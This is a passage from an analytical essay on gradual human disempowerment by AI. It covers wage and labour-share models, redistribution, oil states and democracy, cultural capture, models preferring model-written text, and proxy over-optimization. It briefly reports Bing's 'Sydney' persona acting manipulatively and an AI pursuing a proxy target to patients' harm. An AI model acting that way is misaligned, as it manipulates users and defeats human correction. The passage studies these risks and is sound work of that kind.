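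AI then raises output to 2,000 units, and the workers' share of income falls from 60% to 5%. That still buys them 100 units of goods, two-thirds more than before. But nobody can produce more land, and the workers' share of it also falls from 60% to 5%, a twelfth of what they had, because rents have risen twentyfold along with output while their income, measured in goods, has risen by only two-thirds.

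Whether the workers are better off depends on how much land matters to them. With logarithmic utility, they gain ln(100/60), or about 0.51, from goods and lose ln(60/5), or about 2.48, from land. They gain overall if they spend less than about 17% of their income on land, and lose if they spend more. American households spend about a third of their budgets on housing, though only part of that pays for the land underneath. Land here represents anything that people need, machines can also use, and nobody can easily make more of. Energy and some minerals might also qualify, at least for a while.

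Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two degrees of disempowerment. In *relative disempowerment*, people stay well off, or even get richer, while their share of influence over the economy shrinks. In *absolute disempowerment*, they struggle to meet basic needs even though the economy is rich. Workers in the example who spend little on land are only relatively disempowered. If their share of income fell to 1%, they would have 20 units of goods and a sixtieth of their old land. They could well be absolutely disempowered, even though the economy would be twenty times as productive as before.

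The workers' share also affects which technologies firms develop. A medicine for a disease that only workers get could still be profitable, because workers have 100 units to spend, up from 60. But its developer would have to compete for laboratories and computing power with firms that sell to owners, who have 1,900. Workers would probably do badly where their needs differ from those of owners, and fine otherwise.

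### Why firms would replace people

The example simply assumes that workers' share falls to 5%. Kulveit and colleagues describe four pressures that could push it in that direction.

If AI can choose investments and suppliers faster and better than people, a manager who insists on human approval for every decision will lose customers to a rival who lets AI decide. Training one accountant takes years, whereas a firm can copy an AI accountant for the price of the computing power and run the copies day and night, so investors will also tend to prefer businesses that can grow this way.

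Governance gaps are differences in how the law treats human workers and AI. An employer pays payroll taxes on people and must follow minimum wage and safety rules, while AI comes with few such costs. A firm might therefore replace someone with an AI system that is no better at the job. Finally, there is anticipatory disinvestment. If students expect AI to read X-rays within ten years, fewer of them will train as radiologists and hospitals will pay for fewer training places. The resulting shortage gives hospitals another reason to buy the AI.

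Scalability is probably the most important of the four because it is inherent to software. A legislature could close the governance gaps, and competitive pressure is only as strong as AI's real advantage.

None of these pressures takes money away from humanity as a whole. When a firm replaces its staff with AI, the savings go to shareholders or customers, who are also people. Kulveit and colleagues therefore need a further step, in which owners also hand over their decisions to AI systems because these invest and shop better than people do and work too fast for anyone to supervise. Some AI systems might even effectively own themselves. Most economic activity could then go into projects unrelated to people's needs, such as building computing infrastructure for other purposes. This step is much more speculative, since an owner who delegates everything to an AI adviser can still ask it to buy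 what they want. But even without this step, most people would lose most of their influence over the market.

### When wages fall and when they hold

In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, Korinek and Suh (2024) modelled the path to artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can perform every task people can. They divided all work into very small tasks and ranked them by the computing power a machine needs for each. In their model, automation starts with the tasks that need the least computing power and moves on to those that need more.

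Automating a task makes the economy more productive, which raises the value of the work that only people can do. It also crowds workers into fewer tasks, which lowers the value of that work. If investors build more machines in the meantime, wages rise because human work becomes scarce compared with machines. Wages therefore depend on how fast automation proceeds relative to investment.

In one of Korinek and Suh's examples, the economy has ten units of capital for each unit of labour. Wages rise until machines can do about 80% of tasks. Once machines can do about 83%, wages drop steeply, by around 85% in all. When machines can do ten-elevenths of tasks (91%), an extra unit of labour is worth no more than an extra unit of capital. For most of this path, anyone looking back would see that automation had raised wages, and might reasonably expect it to keep raising them.

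Long-run wages depend on the hardest tasks. If there are always enough tasks that machines can't do yet, wages can rise forever. If human ability has a ceiling, machines eventually reach it and wages collapse, however much people save. In a mixed case, AI automates many jobs in a short burst but a long tail of hard tasks remains, so wages collapse and then recover as investment catches up. Scarce resources such as minerals worsen the outlook for wages. Automating research improves it, because better technology raises the return on everything, including labour.

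Restrepo (2025) is more cheerful about the same endpoint in *We Won't be Missed*. Given enough computing power, firms would automate all the work that growth depends on, such as producing energy, moving goods and doing science. People might keep some of the other work, such as hospitality and live performance. In both kinds of work, employers would pay people no more than the cost of the computing power that could replace them. The economy would keep growing with computing power, but wages would stop keeping up, and labour's share of income would approach zero.

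Even so, Restrepo proves that workers as a group would earn at least as much as before AGI. If they earned less, a group of them could move to a town without AI, work as people used to, and produce more than they were earning outside. Because workers always have that option, a competitive economy can't pay them less as a group than they could produce there. The proof assumes that labour and computing power are the only scarce resources. A real town would also need land and energy, and would have to outbid AI companies for them. Restrepo expects AGI to help expand the supply of both.

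These two results conflict less than they seem to. In Korinek and Suh's basic model, the wage after full automation equals the wage in an economy with no automation. Restrepo compares wages with those in an economy without computing power. Today's wages already benefit from a great deal of partial automation, so they could fall a long way and still be above either baseline. Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) raise much the same objection in *Discussion*, a reply to Restrepo. They consider the benefit to workers "much less assured" because what matters to people now is the move from partial to full automation.

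Wages and labour's share of income can also move in opposite directions. *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026) finds that more AI lowers labour's share only if firms can fairly easily substitute between AI and workers. In its main calibration, 10% more AI raises output by about 1.4% and wages by about 0.35%, but lowers labour's share by about 1%. This is the mildest form of relative disempowerment, and few workers would object to it. *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* (2026) shows that labour income can survive even as the tasks that need people dwindle to nothing, if investment or better tools make the remaining work valuable enough.

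Averages hide large differences between workers. In Jackson and Kanik's model in *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI* (2026), wages fall for those whose work AI can do, such as customer service staff and routine coders. Pay rises in line with GDP for doctors and teachers, whom AI helps but doesn't replace, and rises even more for the people who build AI.

### Which inventions get made

Firms also choose what to invent, and they may choose too many inventions that replace workers. Suppose a machine would raise an owner's income from $200,000 to $201,200 and cut a worker's from $20,000 to $19,000. Total income rises by $200, so a profit-seeking firm will build the machine. But the worker loses 5% of their income, while the owner gains 0.6%. If well-being rises with the logarithm of income, the worker's loss of well-being is more than eight times the owner's gain.

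*Steering Technological Progress* (Korinek and Stiglitz, 2025) turned this into a general theory. A competitive firm picks the technology that produces the most output, as would a planner using Negishi weights, which value an extra dollar equally whoever receives it. A planner who gave everyone equal weight, and couldn't freely redistribute income, would also consider whose pay each technology raises or lowers and how much an extra dollar would matter to them. Compared with that planner's choice, the market produces too much technology that lowers the pay of the poor.

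If redistribution cost nothing, it would be best to build the machine and have its owner pay the worker $1,100, which would leave each of them $100 better off. The case for steering what gets invented therefore depends on such payments being costly or unlikely, and Korinek and Stiglitz find that it is stronger where safety nets work badly. They also find that as labour loses value, steering first becomes more useful but beyond a certain point achieves little, and governments should then rely more on redistribution.

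In a separate model, Stiglitz argues that markets produce too much labour-saving technology and too much unemployment, even by the first welfare theorem's standard of Pareto efficiency. This could happen, for example, in a town with many people out of work, where a firm that replaces a worker saves the whole wage but society saves nothing if that worker then sits idle. Neither model shows that a real government could tell in advance which inventions will lower wages.

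### Labour market evidence

Labour's share of income has been falling in the United States, though most of the fall came before modern AI. Citing official figures, *Resolving the automation paradox* (2026) puts it at 67.8% in 1987 and 58.4% in 2019. (Kulveit and colleagues call the share remarkably stable at about 60% for over a century, but they use a different data set.) Another official measure, which covers businesses outside farming, was 53.8% in the third quarter of 2025, the lowest since that series began in 1947. These figures can't separate the effect of AI from that of other causes, such as trade and the growing power of large firms. A falling share also doesn't necessarily mean falling pay. *Resolving the automation paradox* estimates that further automation would raise both average wages and inequality.

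Entry-level hiring offers more direct but narrower evidence about AI. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) uses payroll records covering millions of American workers to compare jobs with more and less exposure to AI within the same firms. From late 2022 to mid-2025, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed jobs, such as software development and customer service, fell by 13% relative to the least exposed jobs. Older workers in the same jobs saw no such fall, and pay hardly changed. Comparing jobs within firms rules out the explanation that some companies were doing badly, but other explanations remain. Many technology firms had hired too many programmers during the pandemic, and juniors may have been the easiest to stop hiring.

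Other studies have found very little effect on work or pay. Humlum and Vestergaard (2025), in *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, surveyed 25,000 Danish workers in 11 occupations exposed to AI and linked their answers to official records of pay and hours. Chatbots had no detectable effect on either, and the data ruled out an average effect larger than 2%. Yotzov and colleagues (2026), in *Firm Data on AI*, asked nearly 6,000 executives in four countries about the previous three years, and more than 80% reported that AI had no effect on employment. As of October 2026, Imas, Koh and Legg (2026), in *Organizing Intelligence*, still saw no big effects on employment, although they noted leaner startups and steady or rising demand for experienced managers. All three work at Google DeepMind, which develops AI.

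Very little of this evidence tests the claim that markets would stop serving people whose work had lost its value. The studies cover a few years in which AI took over some tasks in some jobs. On Korinek and Suh's curve, those years could look the same whether wages later collapse or keep rising forever. A shortage of jobs for young programmers also doesn't show that firms have stopped making things young programmers want.

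### Comparative advantage

Many economists would answer that people will always have something to sell because of comparative advantage. Two parties gain from trade even if one is better at everything, because each can specialize in the work for which it gives up the least.

Suppose that in an hour a machine can transcribe 60 pages or repair 4 phones, and a person can transcribe 6 pages or repair 2 phones. The machine is better at both. But each phone the machine repairs means 15 fewer pages transcribed, while each phone the person repairs means only 3 fewer. It makes sense for the person to repair phones and the machine to transcribe, so the person has a job.

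The machine can do the person's hour of repairs in 30 minutes, so the person can charge at most half the machine's hourly cost. That is $30 an hour if the machine costs $60 an hour, but only $1 if it costs $2. As with working horses, comparative advantage guarantees that there is some wage at which a person is worth hiring, but not that anyone could live on it.

This reply therefore holds only if computing power stays expensive. Restrepo expects it to become abundant, and points out that when one trading partner is far larger than the other, the larger one makes both goods and sets their prices. Thompson and colleagues think the change could be slow. They cite an estimate that, for tasks computer vision could already do, employing people would stay cheaper for decades even if the cost of automation halved every year.

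People might also keep their jobs for some time for other reasons. *The Directions of Technical Change* (Koren, Bárány and Wohak, 2026) shows that when AI needs supervision, workers may reasonably refuse to use it even for things it does better than they do, because supervising it takes time they need for something else. Imas and colleagues show that a team of people with different strengths can outperform an AI system that is better than the average person. In their example, coders who team up with writers earn almost three times as much as coders in coder-only firms. But the protection weakens as AI needs less supervision and as AI agents get better at working together. In Imas and colleagues' model, firms made up of AI agents can eventually push human firms out of business quite suddenly.

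### Services that people want from people

Some buyers will want a human even when a machine does the job better. Nobody would pay much to watch robots run the 100 metres, for example. Korinek and Suh call such work "nostalgic jobs", giving priests and judges as examples, and find that enough of these jobs could keep wages growing after full automation became possible. Restrepo is sceptical about some of them, and asks whether parents would turn down a far better AI doctor for a sick child because it lacked the human touch.

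If machines did everything else, labour's share of income would equal the share of all spending that went to human-made services. In the worked example, workers would get their 5% if people spent one dollar in twenty on these services. That seems well within reach, given how much people already spend on restaurants, live music, teachers and carers. Getting back to 60% would require three dollars in five, which seems unlikely. Demand for human services is therefore a good reason to doubt that workers would end up destitute, but a much weaker reason to expect them to keep their influence. Workers would also depend heavily on the tastes of owners, who would do most of the buying.

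### Living off capital

People could also live on income from what they own. *Capital in the 22nd Century*, a December 2025 essay by Trammell and Patel, explains why this has rarely led to runaway inequality. When rich people bought more machines, each extra machine earned less, because someone with two hands has little use for a third hammer. Workers also became more valuable because each had more equipment to use. If robots can operate the hammers, this correction stops working. Capital keeps earning as it accumulates, and its share of income approaches 100%.

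Whom markets serve would then depend on who owns capital. Trammell and Patel measure inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everyone has the same amount and 1 if one person has everything. In the United States it is 0.42 for income and 0.75 for wealth, and it appears to be well over 0.9 for shares in public companies. About a quarter of Americans have no wealth or are in debt, and 42% owned no shares in 2022. About half of the poorer half's wealth is property, mostly their own homes, and a cheap house is of little use for building robots. Many of the most promising AI companies are also private, so ordinary savers can't invest in them directly.

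The economist Brian Albrecht (2026), in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, accepts that capital's share of income could rise a lot but doubts that it would reach 100%. For that to happen, either machines would have to be perfect replacements for people in every task, or investment would have to stay profitable however much capital there already was. Land and other scarce inputs make the second condition harder to meet, and so does AI's progress, because a chip that is obsolete in two years has to earn back its cost quickly. He thinks capital's share might settle at 60% or 70%.

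If workers in the example kept 30% of an output of 2,000, they would have 600 units of goods, ten times what they started with, but only half their old land. They would be better off unless they spent more than about three-quarters of their income on land. Albrecht is right that a labour share of zero is an extreme case. Much of the worry depends on whether the share ends up nearer 30% or 5%, and nobody has evidence that could settle this.

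The technology analyst Ben Thompson raises a different objection. According to Slashdot's *Stratechery Pushes Back on AI Capital Dystopia Predictions*, he finds it contradictory to imagine AI that can do everything while property law stays the same. This is a fair criticism of Trammell and Patel's forecast, but it is not very reassuring, because if property rights might not survive, a portfolio of shares is also poor protection.

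### Redistribution

Governments could also tax the owners and pay everyone else. In the worked example, the owners have 1,900 units of goods after AI arrives. Transferring 100 of them, about 5% of the owners' income, would double what the workers have. Restoring the workers' old share of land and market output would take far more. They would need 60% of all income, which would require a transfer of 1,100 units, or 58% of the owners' income.

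Jackson and Kanik find a similar contrast in their model. The tax needed to keep displaced workers at their old standard of living has to rise at first but can later fall as everyone else gets richer, while the tax needed to give them an equal share of the gains has to keep rising. A rich economy could therefore prevent absolute disempowerment cheaply, but preventing relative disempowerment would be expensive. Even the cheap transfer would require a government willing to tax the people with nearly all the money to support people whose work and taxes it no longer needed.

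## Would governments and culture still answer to people?

A rich government could afford to keep people comfortable after their work lost its value, but something would have to make it do so. The obvious candidate is elections. Kulveit and colleagues argue that elections are only part of the reason governments serve people, and possibly the smaller part. Governments have also needed people to work, pay taxes, fight and obey the law, just as culture has needed people to pass it on. Their full argument for gradual disempowerment makes six claims:

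1. The economy, states and culture broadly give people what they want, but nothing guarantees it.
2. People keep them that way through explicit influence, such as voting, and through the implicit influence that comes from being needed.
3. If AI does the work and the thinking, both kinds of influence weaken, and the results may drift away from what people want.
4. Some systems already reward harmful behaviour, such as selling addictive products, and AI will pursue those rewards more effectively than people do.
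5. The systems affect one another, so a loss of influence in one can cause losses in the others.
6. If all of them drift together, people could end up unable to command resources or influence outcomes, and perhaps unable to keep themselves alive.

This could happen even if every AI system did exactly what its owner asked and none rebelled or sought power. The argument depends mostly on the claim about implicit influence, which is hard to test because every state and culture so far has depended on people.

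### What a state needs from its citizens

A state needs money, soldiers, officials and a population that mostly goes along with it. AI could supply the first three and make the population's consent matter less.

Governments raise more money from taxing work than from anything else, according to Irwin and colleagues. They quote a formula from the economists Korinek and Lockwood for the most that a government could possibly raise this way:

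maximum labour tax revenue ÷ GDP = s ÷ (1 + εs)

Here s is labour's share of income, and ε measures how strongly people cut back on taxable work when taxes rise. If ε is 0.5 and labour gets 60% of income, the ceiling is 46% of GDP. If labour's share falls to 5%, the ceiling is just under 5%. The government wouldn't necessarily be poor, because it could tax AI companies instead. But its budget would then depend on how well a few companies did, and much less on whether millions of people were healthy, educated and employed.

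Needing soldiers has also made governments more generous. Britain gave the vote to nearly all men, and to many women, in 1918, after four years of mass warfare. The United States lowered the voting age to 18 in 1971, while it was drafting men too young to vote. Soldiers can also refuse orders. In February 1917 the Russian government told the Petrograd garrison to fire on demonstrators. Some units did, but then regiment after regiment mutinied, and the Tsar abdicated within a week. Autonomous weapons would not refuse to fire out of sympathy for the crowd, and a government with enough of them would have less reason to keep its soldiers' families happy.

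Officials have a less visible form of the same power. A clerk can delay an unjust order, leak it or deliberately lose the file. AI officials would probably be faster and cheaper and take fewer bribes, so citizens might well welcome them. Kulveit and colleagues expect real benefits, including less crime and better public services. They also expect laws that AI drafts and interprets to become too complicated for people to follow without AI.

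Governments depend on consent. Most people pay their taxes and obey the law without being forced to, and forcing them would be very expensive. A general strike is a serious threat because most work stops. If AI ran the power stations and ports, a strike would stop much less, and AI surveillance might let the police break up a protest before it began.

History only partly supports this, because states have often needed people without treating them well. The economy of the American South depended on enslaved people, yet the law gave them almost no rights. Rulers have had to bargain mainly when they needed people's willing cooperation and people could withhold it.

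Some groups also do well without being much needed. Most pensioners neither work nor fight, yet rich democracies spend heavily on them, largely because they vote. Farming produces just over 1% of the European Union's output but receives about 30% of its budget. Explicit influence can evidently last for decades after a group loses its economic importance. But the governments that support pensioners and farmers still need most of their population, including the pensioners' children, and no government has yet been able to do without nearly all of its people.

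### Oil and democracy

The closest real cases are *rentier states*, which get most of their income from selling a resource such as oil, so they depend less on taxing their citizens. *Was the End of the Cold War the Beginning of the Oil Curse?* (Political Violence at a Glance, 2018) summarizes the theory as "no taxation, no representation": rulers who don't need their citizens' money can ignore demands for a say in government spending, and can use the oil money to buy the loyalty of the army and the elite.

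Irwin and colleagues overstate the case when they write that most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. Saudi Arabia is a high-income country that provides free health care and doesn't tax its citizens' wages, but Saudis can't vote their government out. In the terms used for the economy, their disempowerment looks more relative than absolute.

Comparing oil states with other countries proves little about how oil affects democracy, since countries like Saudi Arabia and Denmark differ in much besides oil. Haber and Menaldo (2011), in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, therefore followed countries over time, using data going back as far as 1800, to see whether they became less democratic as they relied more on oil and other resources. They found no such tendency, and many of their tests suggested that resources had helped democracy slightly.

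Andersen and Ross (2014), in *The Big Oil Change*, analysed the same data and reached a different conclusion. No country produced $100 worth of oil per person a year before 1918, and only four did in 1949. Until the 1970s, a handful of Western companies kept most of the profits from oil in poorer countries. Then governments nationalised the industry or forced better contracts on the companies. The theory therefore could not apply to most of the two centuries in the data, because few governments relied on oil revenue then.

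Andersen and Ross found the effect when they split the period at 1980. Between 1940 and 1980, countries with and without much oil became democracies at almost the same rate. After 1980, countries without much oil did so more than twice as often, and five times as often if only the bigger producers count as oil countries. Haber and Menaldo had pointed out that most of 53 resource-reliant states grew more democratic over time. But countries without oil made much more progress over the same period, so those states' gains don't rule out the possibility that oil slowed them.

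Later work mostly supports Andersen and Ross. Lall reran the analysis with a better method for handling missing data, which fills each gap with several plausible values, and also found a negative effect that began only after the nationalisations. Andersen, Hamang and Ross (2022), in *Declining Oil Production Leads to More Democratic Governments*, tested the theory in reverse by studying 36 countries whose oil production had peaked and begun to fall. Ten years after the peak, 33 of them were more democratic. Much of the world was becoming more democratic at the time, but relative to that trend, these countries' democracy scores had still risen by an average of 9 percentage points after 15 years, and by about 20 points among larger producers.

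This is fairly good evidence that dictatorships with their own income are harder to turn into democracies. It is much weaker evidence about whether a democracy with such an income would decay, which is the question that matters for most countries likely to get rich from AI.

Norway is the encouraging case. In *Natural Resources Curse or Blessing*, Ploeg (2011) asks why Norway and Botswana did well when many other resource-rich countries did badly. For Norway, timing is surely part of the answer. When companies struck oil in the North Sea in 1969, the country had had universal suffrage for more than fifty years, along with honest courts and a competent civil service, so institutions that already answered to citizens decided what to do with the oil money. Parliament later put it into a public fund and limited how much of it governments could spend each year.

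A history of democracy doesn't always protect a country's institutions. Venezuela had held competitive elections for four decades before its democracy began to fall apart after 1999. Norway's government has also continued to depend on its people, most of whom work outside the oil industry, pay high taxes, and can be called up for military service. Norway therefore shows that good institutions can survive when a government has a large income of its own, but not that they would survive if the government no longer needed workers, soldiers or officials.

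In that respect the comparison with oil probably understates the problem, because oil revenue replaces only taxes. In another respect AI resembles oil before the 1970s, when private companies kept the profits. Andersen and Ross found that oil had no strong effect on democracy in that period. If governments tax AI heavily to support everyone else, they move towards the arrangement under which oil started to hold democracy back, but if they don't, most people have much less to live on.

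### How people filter ideas

People influence culture mostly without trying to. A recipe spreads because people like the food, and a slang word disappears when they stop saying it. Kulveit and colleagues treat ideas and customs as competing for people's attention, somewhat as species compete for territory. Some ideas and customs spread because they help the people who adopt them, while others, such as conspiracy theories, spread by exploiting human weaknesses.

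Ideas have depended on people to survive, which has limited how harmful a successful idea can be, since one that ruins its followers eventually has none left. The Shakers, an American religious sect, forbade sex and relied on converts and adopted children for new members. They had several thousand members in the mid-19th century and have a handful today. The limit is loose, and terrible ideas have lasted for centuries despite it. But an ideology that AI systems wrote, spread and discussed among themselves wouldn't need human followers.

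*Memetic Capture* (Sahoo, 2026) divides the cultural work that AI could take over into production, selection and participation. Production is writing the stories, songs and news. Selection is deciding which of them reach an audience, and recommendation algorithms already do much of this. Participation is the talk through which people form and change their opinions, and AI companions, tutors and therapists increasingly take part in it. If AI took over all three, a person might still choose a film every evening, but an AI would have written the films, compiled the list and discussed the options with them as a friend.

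Models have already helped keep an idea alive on a small scale. In early 2023, Microsoft's Bing chatbot sometimes called itself Sydney and became moody, defensive and manipulative. Users shared the conversations, journalists wrote about them, and the text ended up in the training data of later models. Kulveit and colleagues report that models from other companies will fall into a Sydney-like character after a few lines of prompting. The harm was slight, and people did much of the spreading because they found Sydney funny or alarming, but the character has lasted partly because models can easily reproduce it.

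AI could also change culture faster than people can adapt. Societies slowly learned to distrust spam and to worry about social media, which Kulveit and colleagues compare to developing antibodies. If AI can test thousands of versions of a political message in an afternoon, people may see the most persuasive one long before they learn to resist it.

This may not feel like a loss. Many Indigenous artists in North America have better tools and larger audiences than ever, but their cultures have little influence over the governments they live under. Kulveit and colleagues suggest that all human culture could end up in a similar position.

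Sahoo goes further and argues that people may not notice cultural disempowerment. They notice when they lose a job, but culture shapes what they want, so they may come to like whatever AI gives them. This is possible, but almost no evidence could count against it, because contentment and complaint would both fit. For now, people do complain loudly about social media and AI-generated text. Sahoo also argues that a distorted culture distorts politics and the economy, and says social media algorithms have already radicalised political debate. That claim about algorithms is less certain than *Memetic Capture* suggests. When researchers altered the feeds of Facebook and Instagram users for three months around the 2020 American election, the users' political attitudes hardly changed.

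### Models that prefer text by models

If AI systems choose things for people, it matters whether they choose as people would. *AI–AI bias* (Laurito, Davis and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 109 products from an online shop, 100 scientific papers and 250 films. Each item already had a description written by a person, and five language models, including OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, each wrote another. For the products, the models were given only a list of features so that they couldn't copy the person's prose. The same five models then saw the person's description of an item alongside a model's and had to recommend one. They saw every pair in both orders, because many models favour whichever option comes first.

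Thirteen research assistants made the same kind of choice without knowing who had written each text. The table shows how often people and models picked the model's text.

| Item | GPT-4's text: people | GPT-4's text: models | GPT-3.5's text: people | GPT-3.5's text: models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Products | 36% | 89% | 29% | 66% |
| Papers | 61% | 78% | 49% | 60% |
| Films | 58% | 70% | 57% | 56% |

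The gap is large for products, moderate for papers, and small or absent for films. Taken at face value, the GPT-4 figures mean that the product descriptions it wrote would be chosen more than half the time once models made a little over a quarter of the choices, even though people picked them only 36% of the time. Sellers would then have good reason to stop writing for people. Laurito and colleagues worry about a "gate tax", under which anyone who wants an AI assistant to pick their work has to pay for an AI to write it up.

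Żatuchin (2026), in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, rebuilt the results from 21,828 individual choices and confirmed them. He also checked whether each model favoured its own writing. On average, models chose their own text only 1.9 percentage points more often than their general tastes predicted, which could easily be chance. A five-point preference would almost certainly have shown up. The models therefore seem to share one taste, which pushes their choices in the same direction. That is arguably worse for human writers than if every model favoured itself, because those preferences would partly cancel out.

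It isn't clear what the models are responding to. Yu (2025) points out in *Addressing the broader implications of AI–AI bias in decision-making systems* that nobody told them which text came from a model, so they may favour a style without recognising its source. Some of their choices may even be right, if the model-written description was clearer. Only six human assistants judged each type of item, which is too few to establish what people in general prefer. The models also date from 2023 and 2024, and newer ones may have different preferences. The experiment shows that models can filter text quite differently from people, but not how much that has changed what people read or buy.

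### How one loss leads to another

People have usually defended themselves in one part of society by using their influence in another. When employers treated workers badly, workers voted for labour laws. When governments censored newspapers, people passed around banned books. Kulveit and colleagues argue that influence in one part of society can be used just as well against people in another. Tobacco companies, for example, spent decades using their money to win favourable laws and buy attractive advertising.

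The 2023 Hollywood writers' strike shows that such a defence depends on employers needing people's work. The writers stopped work for 148 days and won limits on how studios could use AI. Their main leverage was that the studios couldn't make their shows without them. If AI could write the shows, the same strike would cost the studios very little. The writers could still ask the government for help, but with lower incomes they would have less to spend on campaigning, while the studios would have more. Many voters might also hear about the dispute from AI systems built by companies like those that own the studios.

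Fixes for these problems can create new ones. If the state pays everyone an income from taxes on AI, that makes up for lost wages but leaves people dependent on a state that no longer needs them. If the state also protects people from manipulative AI content, it gains the power to decide what they may read. Giving voters more direct control would help with both problems, but anyone who could manipulate voters could then steer the state more easily.

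### Would people fight back?

Workers, voters and countries might refuse to go along with this. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, accuses Kulveit and colleagues of *technological determinism*, the view that technology follows its own path and society adapts to it. Their account includes plenty of reinforcing feedback, in which each loss causes further losses, but Jedlička argues that it leaves out balancing feedback, in which a loss provokes people into reversing it.

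Whether people keep half their influence or none could depend on how hard they push back. Suppose they lose 10 points of influence out of 100, and each point lost leads them to lose another half point somewhere else. The total loss is 10 + 5 + 2.5 and so on, which comes to 20 points. If each point lost instead leads them to lose another 1.1, the losses keep growing until no influence is left. But if strikes, protests and new laws win back 0.3 of a point for every point lost, the 1.1 becomes 0.8 and the total loss levels off at 50 points.

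Jedlička's historical examples of resistance to technology are the Luddites, English textile workers who smashed machines in 1811 and 1812, and the Swing Riots of the 1830s, in which farm labourers destroyed threshing machines. Today's examples include hunger strikes outside AI companies, attempts to sabotage training data, and the Hollywood strike. Many of the workers AI threatens are educated professionals, who may find it easier to organise than hand-weavers did. Countries will probably also respond differently from one another, which makes a single worldwide decline less likely.

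He also argues that the expectation of powerful AI could cause an upheaval before the technology arrives, and calls this a "social singularity". Warnings about disempowerment could then turn out to be wrong because they frightened people into preventing it.

The criticism is partly unfair, because Kulveit and colleagues do ask whether people would notice and organise, and they propose ways to intervene. They doubt that opposition would be enough, because the pressures to adopt AI come from every side and automated policing could contain unrest. The Luddites' example isn't very reassuring either, since Parliament made machine-breaking punishable by death, the army put the movement down, and the machines stayed. Jedlička admits that the direct effects of such revolts were often short-lived, that a failed revolt can strengthen those it opposed, and that people might still lose control permanently.

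He is right that a smooth, unopposed decline is unlikely, but whether opposition would keep its strength is a harder question. The 0.3 in the arithmetic may not stay at 0.3, because people who have lost most of their influence have less to fight back with. Opposition that might stop the decline if it started early might achieve nothing if it started twenty years later.

### What politicians are saying

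In *Meeting the Coming Wave*, Chueri and Törnberg (2026) looked for an early response in 1,514,950 speeches from 33 national parliaments between January 2023 and April 2026. They searched for terms related to AI and automation, then used a language model to pick out the 5,317 speeches that connected AI with work and sort them by what the speaker proposed. In a sample of 538 speeches, the model's judgments of relevance matched a human coder's 98% of the time.

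The share of politicians' speeches that discussed AI and work roughly tripled, from about 0.2% in 2023 to 0.6% in early 2026. But 55.2% of the responses they proposed were ways to encourage AI, such as investment and help for firms adopting it. Another 21.8% were regulation or restriction, 20.6% were training, and only 2.3% were compensation such as income support. Over a third of the talk about regulation concerned copyright and the creative industries, where workers are unusually well organised.

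Parties disagree mainly about whether AI is a threat. About nine in ten radical-left speeches that took a view described it as a threat to work, while right-wing parties called it an opportunity in 80–86% of theirs. Social democrats mentioned threat and opportunity about equally. Parties in government were keener on AI than parties in opposition, even after allowing for ideology.

So far, politics is doing more to speed up AI adoption than to slow it, which fits Kulveit and colleagues' argument better than Jedlička's. But this evidence comes from speeches rather than laws, and studies have found only small effects of AI on employment to date, so parliaments have had few job losses to compensate. Compensation makes up a tiny share of the debate now, but that share could grow quickly after a wave of layoffs.

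Public anger may not produce the balancing feedback that Jedlička expects. Jacobs (2026), in *What is Work For?*, surveyed 8,234 working-age adults in Britain, the United States, Denmark and India. Workers who expected AI to harm jobs in their industry tended to be more pessimistic about politics and more likely to consider the system "rigged". The link was strongest among people who valued their work for its purpose, company or status. A fifth of workers said they would refuse to give up their job even for 120% of their pay. The survey can't show that fear of AI causes the pessimism, since people who are pessimistic in general may expect the worst of both AI and politics. But it suggests a guaranteed income might not calm a backlash.

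Voters angry about being replaced by AI could end up strengthening parties that want to adopt it quickly. Chueri and Törnberg note that earlier automation pushed exposed workers towards the radical right, and in their data the radical right favours rapid adoption of AI nearly as strongly as the mainstream right does.

### What would tell the two accounts apart

Almost any victory over AI today fits both accounts, because employers and governments still need people. Better evidence will come from cases where people win something from institutions that could manage without them. Jedlička's account would gain support if workers who had already been replaced by AI and could no longer strike got parliaments to pass limits that companies disliked, and those limits were still in force ten years later. A sharp rise in talk of compensation and regulation after visible job losses would support it more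 weakly.

Kulveit and colleagues' argument would be stronger if such laws passed but exemptions steadily weakened them, or if large protests stopped changing policy once police forces had automated. They also suggest tracking AI's share of GDP, how many major company decisions AI makes, how much popular culture people still create, and how complex laws become. These figures would show how far AI had replaced people, but not whether institutions had stopped serving people. A more direct test would be whether governments follow public opinion less closely once they rely on AI revenue, compared with similar governments that don't rely on it.

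## Does trial and error still work when AI optimizes better than its correctors?

Even if governments and companies kept listening to people, people would still have to notice that a technology was doing harm before they could complain about it. So far they have mostly done this through trial and error, which works even though people are bad at saying in advance what they want. Nobody who bought an early gas heater specified that it mustn't poison people, but when some did poison people, somebody redesigned them.

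AI systems also work from incomplete instructions. A *proxy objective* is a measurable stand-in for what people want that leaves part of it out. Exam results stand in for education, and clicks for interesting articles. Nobody could run a large organisation without proxies, and most proxies do some good. But a proxy that helps when people pursue it half-heartedly can do a lot of damage when something pursues it very well.

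### Too much of the measured good

Suppose a hospital has 10 units of staff time to divide between treating more patients (a), which its managers measure, and taking more care with each patient (b), which they don't. The value to patients is ln a + ln b, so doubling either a or b adds the same amount. The hospital starts with a = 2 and b = 8, and then the managers begin to reward treating more patients.

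| Numbers treated (a) | Care taken (b) | Value to patients |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | 2.77 |
| 5 | 5 | 3.22 |
| 8 | 2 | 2.77 |
| 9.9 | 0.1 | −0.01 |
| 9.99 | 0.01 | −2.30 |

At first the target works exactly as the managers hoped. By the third row the patients are back where they started, and after that they end up much worse off. In the last step, the measured good rises by less than 1%, while the value to patients falls by about five times as much as the hospital gained in the first step.

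Human staff would probably never reach the last row. They get tired, ignore memos and care about their patients, so they might end up near the even split. Everyone would then conclude that the target was a good one, which would be true for that staff but would tell them very little about what an AI would do with the same target.

Someone who watches the wards can prevent the damage by changing the target once the hospital reaches the even split, and again whenever it drifts away, but only if they act quickly enough. If the hospital shifts one unit a month, it reaches the best split after three months and is back where it started after six. If AI lets it reorganise ten times as fast, it is back where it started after 18 days, and an inspector who visits twice a year arrives far too late.

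### When the damage has no limit

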